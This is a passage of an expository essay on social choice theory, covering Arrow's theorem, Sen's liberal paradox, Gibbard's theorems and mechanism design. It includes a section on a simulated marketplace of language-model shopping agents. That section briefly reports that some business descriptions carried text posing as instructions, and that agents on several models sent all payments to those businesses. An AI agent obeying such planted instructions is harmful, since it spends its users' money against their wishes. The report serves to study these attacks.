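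A more basic difficulty is that bids measure what people will pay, not how much welfare each would gain. Denis concedes that the £5 bidder may be poorer and may benefit more from the item. Someone who bids £6 would rather have the item and £6 less than go without it, which is still a ranking, but of alternatives that differ in money. If society uses such bids to decide whether Ann or Bob should have a vase, its choice depends on how they rank alternatives other than those two. This gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it doesn't show that money makes Arrow's conditions compatible.

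Bids don't guarantee an ordering either. Suppose Ann would pay £5 for a vase that Bob owned, but would want £8 to sell it if she owned it. Bob would pay £6 and would want £9. People often ask more than they would pay, partly because owning something valuable makes them richer. Bob's £6 wouldn't buy the vase from Ann, and Ann's £5 wouldn't buy it from Bob, so judged by these sums, the vase should stay with whoever already owns it. The ranking therefore reverses when the owner changes, as it did with bread and wine, whereas Denis suggests that numerical inputs could at worst produce a tie.

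### AI agents that shop for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of language-model agents, built at Microsoft. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent answers for each business. Assistants can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. In one set of markets the businesses sold Mexican meals, and in another they sold building contractors' services. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

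Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. If V is what it's worth to a customer to have the whole request met, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, the customer's utility is

U = V × F − P

The researchers set V at twice the average price of the requested items. If a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 for it at a restaurant with live music gets a utility of $12. One who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music gets −$10, because a partial match is worth nothing in this model. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

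For comparison, the researchers calculated the welfare that simpler ways of choosing would produce, and the highest welfare possible. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models produced more welfare than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu regardless of the extras. When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum. Newer models have since replaced them.

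In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more when the search returned more, but this didn't improve its outcomes.

With every model, agents also strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases they hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, though the weakest bias they report, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 60% against 13.3%, or 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a better one arrives later,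 and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why longer lists reduced welfare.

The outcome therefore depends on how fast businesses reply and how easily agents are manipulated, as well as on customers' preferences. Some businesses' descriptions included text that posed as instructions to the agents. Agents using GPT-4o or one of two small open models often sent all the payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. An agent tricked into buying the wrong meal has still acted separately, but its purchase is poor evidence of what the customer wanted.

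Consumer welfare is an evaluative use of social choice theory. The researchers apply it afterwards to compare outcomes, and neither the agents nor the customers use it to decide anything. It gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all, which the market itself doesn't do. It avoids Arrow's result by treating a dollar of utility as equally valuable whoever receives it. The researchers can do this because they assigned the values themselves, whereas in a real market they would have to infer them from behaviour.

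The sum also depends on debatable choices about what to count. If one customer has a utility of $12 and another has −$10, the sum is $2, the same as if each had $1. It also leaves out businesses. Lowering the price of the $10 meal to $8 raises consumer welfare by $2, but the restaurant loses $2, so a sum that included its revenue wouldn't change.

The operator of such a marketplace must choose rules for everyone in it, including how many search results to show. Arrow made a similar point against Buchanan and Tullock in 1963, noting that they themselves put great stress on choosing a constitution. Suzumura (2002), in his *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, writes that a collective body makes social welfare judgments as soon as it designs an economic mechanism with its members' costs and benefits in mind. An operator guided by consumer welfare would show an agent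 running on Claude Sonnet 4 three results rather than a hundred, but businesses further down the list might lose sales that this measure doesn't count.

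## Two people with private choices: Sen's liberal paradox

A sale needs a buyer and a seller to agree, but people decide on their own what to read, what to wear and whether to pray, and most would say they have a right to. Buchanan kept markets out of social choice theory because nobody in them chooses for the group, and that reason seems to apply even more clearly to private choices like these. Amartya Sen nevertheless tried to describe such rights inside the theory. He found that even a very small amount of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle (Arrow's weak Pareto condition).

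Sen's alternatives, like Arrow's, are social states. Some pairs of states differ only in a matter private to one person, such as whether he sleeps on his back or his belly. A person is decisive over a pair if society always follows their strict preference between the two, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair.

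### One book and two readers

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) is famous for an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain as obscene. A man called Prude reads it in state a, a man called Lewd reads it in state b, and nobody reads it in state c.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | c | a |
| Middle | a | b |
| Worst | b | c |

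Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

States a and c differ only in whether Prude reads, so Prude is decisive, and society ranks c above a. States b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads, so Lewd is decisive, and society ranks b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle society ranks a above b. The social ranking is therefore a cycle, with a above b, b above c, and c above a. If society has to choose a state instead of ranking them, no state is left to choose, because Prude's right rules out a, Lewd's right rules out c, and the Pareto principle rules out b.

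This result assumes less than Arrow's theorem. Sen doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and he requires only a social ranking without cycles, not a full ordering. The condition that causes the trouble is one that most people want. Being decisive over a pair is a kind of dictatorship, but the economist Peter Hammond, quoted by Salles and Zhang in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, considers such local dictatorships desirable when they concern suitably personal matters.

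Salles and Zhang examine whether a weaker right would avoid the cycle. Suppose Prude's preference for c over a means only that society may not rank a above c, so that a tie is acceptable. Society can then rank x above y if everybody prefers x, and otherwise call them tied. This rule gives everybody the weaker right over every pair and never produces a strict cycle. But in the book example, it ties a with c and c with b, yet ranks a above b. If the social ranking must be fully transitive, as Arrow required, the impossibility returns. The weaker rights require society to rank c at least as high as a, and b at least as high as c, so it must rank b at least as high as a, even though both men prefer a to b.

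The conflict also depends on each man caring what the other reads. If Prude cared only about his own reading and Lewd only about his, both would be content with b.

If there is only one copy of the book, reading it can hardly be a private decision for each man, because they cannot both decide to read it, as Pattanaik and Xu point out in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006). Salles and Zhang avoid this problem by letting both men read the book. The table shows how each man ranks the four resulting states, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

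| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude 4, Lewd 1 | Prude 2, Lewd 2 |
| **Prude doesn't read** | Prude 3, Lewd 3 | Prude 1, Lewd 4 |

If each man is decisive over his own reading, the Pareto principle produces two cycles instead of one. The table also describes a game in which Prude does better by not reading and Lewd does better by reading, whatever the other does. So only Lewd reads, although both men would have preferred that only Prude did. The two selfish firms at the cable were in the same position.

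### Two people getting dressed

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found an example in which rights conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. Two people, here called Mia and Dev, each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. Mia wants their shirts to match, and Dev wants them to differ. These rankings come from *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura 1992), which made the example central to the dispute.

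| | Mia | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both white | Mia white, Dev blue |
| Second | both blue | Mia blue, Dev white |
| Third | Mia white, Dev blue | both white |
| Worst | Mia blue, Dev white | both blue |

Suppose each person is decisive over any two states that differ only in that person's shirt. When Dev wears white, Mia prefers white, so "both white" ranks above "Mia blue, Dev white". When Mia wears blue, Dev prefers white, so "Mia blue, Dev white" ranks above "both blue". When Dev wears blue, Mia prefers blue, so "both blue" ranks above "Mia white, Dev blue". When Mia wears white, Dev prefers blue, so "Mia white, Dev blue" ranks above "both white", which completes a cycle.

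Gibbard's cycle requires stronger rights than Sen's, because each person has to be decisive over two pairs. It also requires each person's preference about their own shirt to depend on what the other wears. If Mia and Dev each preferred white whatever the other wore, their rights alone would produce no cycle. Still, it would be strange to conclude that two people cannot both have the right to choose a shirt, since people do so every day.

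### Rights as permissions

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen was wrong to treat rights as contributing to a social ranking. On his view, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking can then apply only to what remains open. Once Mia has put on her white shirt, for example, there is no reason to rank the states in which she wears blue.

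The economist Michael Farrell made a similar objection in 1976, which *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes at length. Farrell wrote that if two states differ only in something private to one person, a liberal would say there is no social choice to make between them. He proposed treating such states as socially equivalent and letting society choose only among groups of equivalent states. In the shirt example, single private changes link all four states, so all four are equivalent and society has nothing to decide. Farrell admitted that people would fight over which matters count as private.

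Peter Gärdenfors (1981), Robert Sugden (1985), and Gaertner and colleagues formalised this idea using game forms. According to *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009), these versions all use the game form to represent the rules of a society and treat a right as a permission to act under those rules. Mia has the right to choose her shirt if she may wear either colour and nobody may stop or punish her, whatever she prefers and whatever outcome results.

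Gaertner and colleagues used the shirts to show that this account and Sen's can disagree. Suppose Mia and Dev dress at the same time and know nothing about each other's preferences. Both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. Mia's worst possible result is her third choice if she wears white and her fourth if she wears blue, so she wears white. The same is true for Dev, so he wears white too. But Dev prefers "Mia white, Dev blue" to "both white". If he is decisive over that pair, society must not end up with "both white" while the other state is available, so on Sen's account his right has been violated, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

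If both are hopeful instead, each picks the shirt that could lead to the best possible result. Mia wears white again, but Dev now wears blue. The outcome has changed even though their preferences and the available states are the same. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that the problem is more fundamental than Sen's definition of a right. Social choice theory models a group's choice as a function of its members' preferences, but the outcome of free choices like these need not be a function of preferences alone. Pattanaik and Xu leave open whether a function of both preferences and ways of behaving would work better.

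Pattanaik and Xu trace part of the disagreement to what happens when the menu of available states grows. Suppose Mia owns only a white shirt and Dev knows it. He then chooses between two states and wears blue, as decisiveness requires. Sen's definition also requires that a state rejected from this short menu be rejected from any longer menu that still contains the preferred state. That may be a sensible requirement for a planner who picks outcomes, but once Mia has two shirts, Dev picks only his own shirt, and the outcome depends on hers as well.

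If Mia and Dev each simply pick one shirt, no equilibrium exists. Whenever the shirts match, Dev gains by changing his, and whenever they differ, Mia gains by changing hers. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, proves that no redesign of the procedure creates an equilibrium if each person can still fix their own colour but still cannot guarantee a match or a mismatch. Suppose the shirts match in equilibrium. Mia's action cannot guarantee a match, so Dev has some action that produces a mismatch, which he prefers. If the shirts differ, Dev's action cannot guarantee a mismatch, so Mia has some action that produces a match, which she prefers.

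Letting Dev dress after he has seen Mia's shirt would create an equilibrium, in which Mia wears white and Dev wears blue. But it would also let Dev guarantee a mismatch, which is more than a right to choose his own colour. The usual remedy in game theory is to let people randomise. If Mia cared only about matching and Dev only about differing, each could toss a fair coin, and neither would gain by doing anything else. When there is no equilibrium unless people randomise, the outcome is hard to predict, but this violates nobody's right.

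### Sen's reply

Sen replied to Gaertner and colleagues in 1992, in a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote. He noted that Gaertner's group had itself raised the question of how a society decides which actions to permit. He thought game forms and social choice theory meet at this question. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote, because one also has to examine their content and the reasons for it.

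*On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the rights a railway company grants to its passengers. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The smoker's first choice is to smoke after the non-smoker has left, and the smoker's last choice is not to smoke. The non-smoker most wants clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the company lets the smoker smoke and the non-smoker leave, the only equilibrium outcome is that the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If it instead forbids smoking without the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay in a compartment with clean air.

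In both cases the passengers act separately and each has rights in the game-form sense. The company's choice of rules binds them both and determines which of them gets his way. Suzumura and Yoshihara therefore divide the process into two stages. People first judge the possible sets of rules, and a social choice procedure combines their judgments into a social ranking. They then act separately under the chosen rules. The procedure has to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions, and Suzumura and Yoshihara identify circumstances in which it can do so while selecting rules that are liberal and efficient.

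Sen's reply is a good answer to the claim that game forms make social choice theory unnecessary. Someone has to decide whether to allow smoking in trains, and a right to act alone doesn't settle it, because both passengers can claim one. But the reply doesn't justify defining a right as decisiveness. A society could use a faultless social choice procedure to choose its dress rules and permit both colours, and Mia and Dev could still both arrive in white.

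### How the conflict returns

According to Gotoh and colleagues, *The liberal paradox* (Pattanaik, 1996) and *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) found natural versions of Sen's conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle even when rights are described as game forms. An earlier article, *Rights and Social Choice* (1987), argued that Sen's theorem shows no real conflict between the two. Its position was roughly that the paradox comes only from a bad description of rights, so a better description should remove it.

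Peleg derives one such result from the work of Deb and colleagues. A person can veto an outcome if one of their actions rules it out whatever the others do. The result is that if two people can both veto the same outcome, then for some preferences the game has an equilibrium that everybody likes less than some other outcome.

To prove this, let z be the outcome that both people can veto, and suppose each takes an action that excludes it, so that some other outcome, y, results. Suppose also that everybody ranks z first, y second and everything else lower. If one of the two changes their action, the other's veto still excludes z. If anybody else changes theirs, both vetoes still exclude it. So nobody can reach z by changing only their own action, and nobody prefers any other outcome to y. Therefore y is an equilibrium outcome, although everybody prefers z.

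Personal liberty readily gives people such vetoes. Dev and Mia can each veto any of the four shirt outcomes by wearing the colour it doesn't assign them. If both of them liked "both blue" best and "both white" second, they could get stuck wearing white. This isn't very alarming, because "both blue" would also be an equilibrium, and a short conversation would probably get them there.

In the book example, conversation alone doesn't help. Either man can veto the state in which only Prude reads, Prude by not reading and Lewd by reading. Each veto is a dominant strategy, so both men use theirs, even though both prefer the vetoed state to the one they get. No social ranking is involved, so there is no cycle. The part of Sen's theorem that survives is that leaving people free to act in private matters can lead to an outcome that they all like less than another. Unlike Sen's theorem, this version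 needs an assumption about behaviour, because it concerns what people do with their rights.

Another theorem of Peleg's connects game forms directly to aggregation rules. It replaces the Pareto principle with a weaker unanimity condition, which requires only that if everybody ranks the same state first, the group chooses that state alone. Some rules satisfy both this condition and minimal liberalism. In Sen's original example, such a rule has to choose b, because the two rights exclude a and c. The unanimity condition doesn't apply there, because Prude and Lewd rank different states first.

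A rule that respects both conditions exists as a function from preferences to outcomes, but Peleg proves that no game form has exactly the choices of such a rule as its equilibrium outcomes, so separate action cannot reproduce it. Suppose b is an equilibrium outcome in Sen's example, and then change Prude's ranking to a, b, c, the same as Lewd's. Nothing that ranked below b for either man now ranks above it, so if neither could gain by changing his action before, neither can now, and b is still an equilibrium outcome. But both men now rank a first, so unanimity requires the group to choose a alone, which rules out b.

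### Bargaining over rights

Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may bargain their rights away. Prude and Lewd could sign an agreement that Prude reads and Lewd doesn't, which gives both men their second choice instead of their third. To see how this fits Peleg's results, suppose each man can sign or refuse, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If only one man signs, he does what he would have done without the agreement. Both men signing is then an equilibrium, because a man who refuses ends up with his third choice or worse. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, because one signature has no effect without the other, so the agreement makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

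This may explain why experts can seem to disagree about whether the paradox survives. In a survey of the field, Yoshihara (2005) concludes that liberal values and the Pareto principle are generally compatible under game forms, because some game forms meet plausible standards of liberty and have efficient outcomes among their equilibria. Peleg's veto result is consistent with this conclusion, since it shows that such a game form can also have bad equilibria.

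Bargaining has its own problems. Somebody would have to check that Prude is really reading, which fits poorly with the aim of protecting his liberty. Some rights are also widely thought to be inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up. McQuillin and Sugden adapt a case from Friedrich Hayek, in which a mine owner offers a man work on condition that he attend a particular church. The rules might allow the worker to sign away his freedom of worship along with his labour, or they might allow him to sell his labour but leave him free to skip church whatever he has signed.

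Each person or pair can guarantee the same outcomes under both sets of rules. The worker can refuse the job and choose whether to go to church, the owner can refuse to hire him, and together they can bring about any combination of work and worship. McQuillin and Sugden conclude that a list of these outcomes isn't enough to describe rights. We also need to know whether people who have acted together remain free to act separately afterwards.

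### What outcomes leave out

A ranking of outcomes also leaves out how each outcome came about. If a uniform code forces Mia and Dev into white, the shirts are the same as when both choose white, but they have exercised a right only when they choose. The ranking doesn't include what people knew when they acted, whether they were cautious or hopeful, or who moved first, all of which can change what happens.

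Permissions to act don't fully describe rights either. Employers may fire workers for laziness but not for their religion, even though the physical act of firing is the same in both cases. Pattanaik and Xu point out that whether the employer has violated a right depends on the motive.

Whether a right has been violated can also depend on the right-holder's own preferences. Pattanaik and Xu imagine an orthodox society whose laws have just begun to allow women to go out without an escort. A woman stays at home because she knows that her husband will punish her if she goes out, although he has no right to. Staying at home is worth 100 to her, and going out and being punished is worth 10. If going out unpunished would be worth 40, she would have stayed at home anyway, and Pattanaik and Xu doubt that her husband has actually violated her right. If it would be worth 120, she stays at home only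 because she fears punishment, and they think he has violated it. Her action and the outcome are the same in both cases, and only her preferences differ.

A social ranking starts from preferences, and some comparisons between outcomes don't depend on how the outcomes came about. Prude and Lewd both prefer that only Prude reads the book rather than only Lewd, whether they act separately, sign an agreement or obey a censor. An observer who ranks that state above the one they reach is right about what the two men want, but it doesn't follow that anyone may make Prude read the book.

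One can also include some of the missing facts in the alternatives. Gotoh and colleagues treat a woman remaining single after two proposals and a woman remaining single after none as different social states. Suzumura and Yoshihara go further and let people rank outcomes paired with the rules that produced them. Arrow had similarly noted in 1963 that a person might prefer to reach a given distribution of goods through a free market than through government rationing. With alternatives like these, a society can rank "both white, by choice" above "both white, by order". But it still cannot choose "both white, by choice" for Mia and Dev, because if it picks their shirts, they have not chosen them.

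## Gibbard's theorem on any rule that turns actions into outcomes

In 1973, a year before he published the shirt example, Allan Gibbard proved a theorem that covers both putting on a shirt and casting a ballot, since both are actions. The theorem is the most serious problem for the claim that social choice theory needs a collective decision, because its agents don't have to vote, decide anything for the group, or even know that a rule exists.

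### Dominant strategies and dictators

The theorem is about game forms. A game form is a function g from the agents' actions to an outcome (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*, lecture slides on the 1973 paper). An action can be a whole plan, such as "wait until the other program has finished, then send", so the theorem also covers agents that react to one another.

Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if every agent has a dominant strategy however it ranks the outcomes. A dictator is an agent that can force any possible outcome by its own action, whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

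It follows that any voting rule with at least three possible results either has a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misstating their preferences, as plurality rule would have rewarded the Germans at the lunch for claiming to like wine best. Mark Satterthwaite proved this version independently. Voters may not know enough to take advantage of such an opportunity, or may be too honest, as Vlek points out. Outside elections, the difficulty is that a program's best action may depend on what the other programs do. Honesty is not at issue there, since a program that sends at full speed isn't misstating anything.

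In a case without ballots, one agent picks top or bottom, the other picks left or right, and the outcome is a, b or c.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | b |
| **Bottom** | c | a |

Suppose the first agent ranks the outcomes a, b, c from best to worst. If the second agent picks left, the first should pick top, which gives a instead of c. If the second picks right, the first should pick bottom, which gives a instead of b. So the first agent has no dominant strategy. Neither agent is a dictator, because neither can force any outcome alone. An agent in this table has a dominant strategy only if it ranks a in the middle, as in two of the six rankings without ties.

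Rearranging the table wouldn't help. A dictator needs a different action for each outcome, so an agent with two actions can't be a dictator over three or more outcomes. By Gibbard's theorem, every two-by-two table with three or four different outcomes therefore leaves some agent without a dominant strategy for some ranking. The table for the shared cable has four outcomes, and the firms that needed both files had no dominant strategy.

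### How the proof uses Arrow's theorem

Vlek outlines the proof, which turns the game form into an aggregation rule. Suppose every agent has a dominant strategy for every ranking, and ignore ties for simplicity. Let v be the function that maps each profile of rankings to the outcome that results when every agent plays a dominant strategy for its ranking.

We can build a social ranking from v by comparing outcomes two at a time. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everybody's ranking without changing anyone's order between them, and put all the other outcomes below in a fixed order. Whichever of the two v then returns ranks higher socially. v must return x or y. Suppose the agents start from any actions that produce x and switch to their dominant strategies one at a time. No switch makes the switching agent worse off, and everybody ranks x and y above everything else, so the outcome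 after each switch is still x or y.

This ranking satisfies weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers x to y, no switch can move the outcome away from x. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the comparison depends only on how people order x and y.

The "beats" relation also has no cycles. Suppose we move three outcomes x, y and z to the top of every agent's ranking, and v returns x. We then move z back down, leaving only x and y on top. If an agent's new ranking changed the outcome from x to something else, that agent must have preferred x under its old ranking and the other outcome under its new one. But no outcome has moved above x in any agent's ranking, so v still returns x, and x beats y. By the same reasoning, x beats z. The three outcomes therefore can't form a cycle, because in a cycle no outcome beats both of the others.

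By Arrow's theorem, the social ranking has a dictator, and a similar argument shows that this agent can force any outcome in the original game form.

The proof of Gibbard's theorem uses Arrow's theorem to show that there is a dictator, and to do so it constructs a social ranking that nobody in the system has ever used. One could still classify the theorem as game theory, since it is about dominant strategies.

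### Two painted walls

Suppose two neighbours each paint their own wall white or blue, and each cares only about their own wall. There are four outcomes. Each neighbour has a dominant strategy, which is to paint their wall the colour they like, and neither is a dictator, because neither can choose the colour of the other's wall.

This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because a game form is straightforward only if each player has a dominant strategy for *every* ranking of the outcomes. Counting ties, there are 75 ways to rank four outcomes. A neighbour who cares only about their own wall can have only three of these rankings, depending on whether they prefer white, prefer blue or don't mind. Mia and Dev's shirts have the same game form as the walls, but Mia had no dominant strategy because she wanted to match.

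People can care about each other's walls and still have dominant strategies. Someone who wants her own wall white whatever her neighbour does should paint it white, even if she also hates it when her neighbour's wall is blue. In half of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties, one colour is best for her whatever her neighbour chooses. In the other half, her best colour depends on her neighbour's. Barberà notes in *Individual and Group Strategy Proofness of Voting Rules* that suitable restrictions on preferences may reverse the negative result. He pays special attention to separable preferences, where what someone wants in one respect doesn't depend on the others.

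Gibbard's theorem has no force in the example of the walls, where each agent cares only about its own affairs, but this defence of the claim is weaker where agents want the same goods. According to Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that the difficulty remains in an economy of private goods even when preferences are selfish. If the range of possible preferences is large enough, no rule can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy while always reaching an efficient allocation that everybody likes at least as much as not trading. A later result shows that with only two traders, any efficient rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy must be dictatorial.

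Money helps if people value it the same way regardless of the outcome. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid gives every bidder a reason to bid what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Similar schemes exist for group decisions, but the payments generally don't add up to zero, so money has to enter or leave the group.

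### Adding chance

The 1973 theorem covers only rules without chance, but many systems use chance. For example, two computers that try to use a cable at the same moment may each wait a random time before trying again. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability for each alternative. A voter manipulates such a rule by casting a false ballot that gives the voter a higher expected utility than an honest one.

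Gibbard proved that if nobody can ever manipulate the rule, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or limits the result to two fixed alternatives. One of his examples is to draw a ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two alternatives from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, and he calls both methods unattractive.

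Voters can still gain by voting dishonestly when a rule uses chance only to break ties. Suppose two voters rank x first, two rank y first, and you rank z first, y second and x last. If you vote honestly under plurality rule, x and y tie and a coin toss decides. If you vote for y instead, y wins outright.

If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never select one that everybody ranks below another, the only remaining rules are lotteries over dictators. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship is equivalent, under certain assumptions, to training on pooled ratings. But random dictatorship can give everybody a lower expected utility than another choice would. Suppose one voter values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, while another values z at 1, y at 0.9 and x at 0. Picking one of them at random as dictator gives each an expected utility of 0.5, but choosing y would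 give each 0.9. Gibbard shows that a rule must have a fixed dictator if nobody can manipulate it and it never passes up a choice that would give everybody a higher expected utility.

These results apply to ballots, and the main one requires rankings without ties. With ties, a few more rules are possible, such as a dictatorship in which a deputy chooses among the dictator's equal favourites. Gibbard considered other kinds of action in a paper the following year.

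### The social choice function inside a system

The function v in Gibbard's proof needs dominant strategies, but one can define a similar function without them. Suppose the agents' actions depend on their preferences in some regular way. Let R be the profile, s(R) the actions that the agents take when they have those preferences, and g the game form. Then

f(R) = g(s(R))

is then a social choice function, even though no part of the system collects preferences. If this works in general, the premise that separately acting agents have no aggregation rule is false wherever their behaviour is predictable.

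How well it works depends on s. Suppose the agents in the top-and-left table always reach an equilibrium if one exists, without randomising. The table shows what happens for three profiles.

| First agent's ranking | Second agent's ranking | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b, c | a |
| b, c, a | b, c, a | b or c |
| a, b, c | b, c, a | none |

When both agents rank a first, there are two equilibria (top-left and bottom-right), but both give a, so f is well defined. When both rank b first and a last, c is an equilibrium even though both prefer b, because either agent would get a by switching alone. With the last profile, one of the agents always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium.

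A different assumption about behaviour gives a different f. Suppose both agents rank a above b and b above c, and each cautiously picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The first picks top and the second picks right, so they get b, although both prefer a. This f therefore violates weak Pareto. That is useful to know about a system in which nobody votes, but the table and the caution together cause the violation, since agents who reached an equilibrium would get a.

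### Designing the actions

Implementation theory works in the other direction, starting with the outcome somebody wants for each profile and looking for a game form whose equilibria produce it. In an example from Eric Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), an energy authority has to choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their preferences depend on whether they care mostly about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2). Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority doesn't.

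| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It could ask them which state they are in, and toss a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2", and Bob always answers "state 1" for the opposite reason. The authority does better by letting Alice pick top or bottom and Bob pick left or right:

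| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is a dominant strategy for Bob, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice's best response is top, so they get oil. In state 2, bottom is dominant for Alice and Bob's best response is right, so they get gas. In each state only one of them has a dominant strategy, so this is consistent with Gibbard's theorem.

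Not every goal can be achieved this way. Maskin found that the authority's rule must be monotonic, which means that if the rule selects an outcome, it must still select that outcome after preferences change, as long as the outcome doesn't fall relative to any other in anyone's ranking.

To see why, suppose the only change from state 1 is that Alice now prefers nuclear to coal, and that the authority wants oil before the change and nuclear after it. Gas is still the only outcome Alice prefers to oil, and Bob's preferences are the same. As in Peleg's argument about Prude and Lewd, anyone who could gain by switching now could have gained before, so oil remains an equilibrium outcome whatever game form the authority uses.

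Plurality rule isn't monotonic. Milk won under this rule at the lunch. If the two Frenchmen come to prefer beer to wine, milk stays at the bottom of their ranking, but beer now wins by 5 to 4. Maskin and Sjostrom report that when there are at least three alternatives and voters can rank them in any order, no game form produces only plurality winners in equilibrium. The same is true of the Borda count.

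With three or more agents, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, adds a condition called no veto power, which requires the rule to select any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. In the proof, as Maskin and Sjostrom present it, every agent announces the whole profile and an outcome. If all agree, they get that outcome, provided the rule selects it for the announced profile. If one agent dissents, it gets the outcome it names only if, according to the profile the others announced, it doesn't prefer that outcome to the one they announced.

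If the announced profile is true, no one gains by dissenting. If it is false and the agreed outcome is wrong for the true profile, then by monotonicity the outcome must have fallen below some alternative in at least one agent's ranking, and that agent gains by naming the alternative. A further rule covers cases with more disagreement. Maskin and Sjostrom say that mechanisms like this aren't meant to be realistic.

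### What follows when nobody designed the rule

An energy authority that compares outcomes and chooses a game form is already making a collective decision, so a defender of the claim can accept all of implementation theory. But the argument that equilibrium outcomes are monotonic holds for every game form, including one that arose by accident, without an authority to choose it.

If agents reach equilibria, monotonicity partly answers Ian Little's complaint that he saw no reason why the social order under one set of tastes should correspond to the order under another. Like Arrow's independence condition, it connects different preference profiles, although nobody looked for a rule that would satisfy monotonicity.

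A harder problem is that f must give a single outcome for each profile. Maskin and Sjostrom state a theorem about rules that give exactly one outcome for every profile of rankings without ties. If such a rule has at least three possible outcomes, and the equilibria of some game form produce exactly the rule's outcome for every profile, then some agent always gets its favourite. So in any system with three or more outcomes and no such agent, some profiles have several equilibrium outcomes or none. The top-and-left table has examples of both.

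So under equilibrium behaviour, f(R) = g(s(R)) is usually not a function on all profiles unless something other than preferences selects among the equilibria. One can let the rule return a set of outcomes instead. For three or more agents, there is a game form whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly those for which no alternative is better for everybody. But for most profiles this set is large, and it doesn't determine which outcome will occur. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard repeats his earlier argument that it makes no sense to study how voters might manipulate a rule that allows ties without considering how the ties are broken. Similarly, for the firms that needed both files, we have to consider how one of the two equilibria is selected.

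Agents may not reach an equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom describe learning to play one as a difficult problem, and note that behaviour in experiments can depend on irrelevant features such as the labels on the actions. The language models that nearly always settled on M over Q are an example of this dependence on labels.

### Whether language models have one ordering

Whether a language model has a single ordering to put into the profile is an empirical question. Previous work, including Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), treated a model's inconsistent choices as noise around a single scale of values. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this assumption on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

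Each model had to choose between the two items in every pair from sets of 50, with each pair presented in both orders and with four wordings. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

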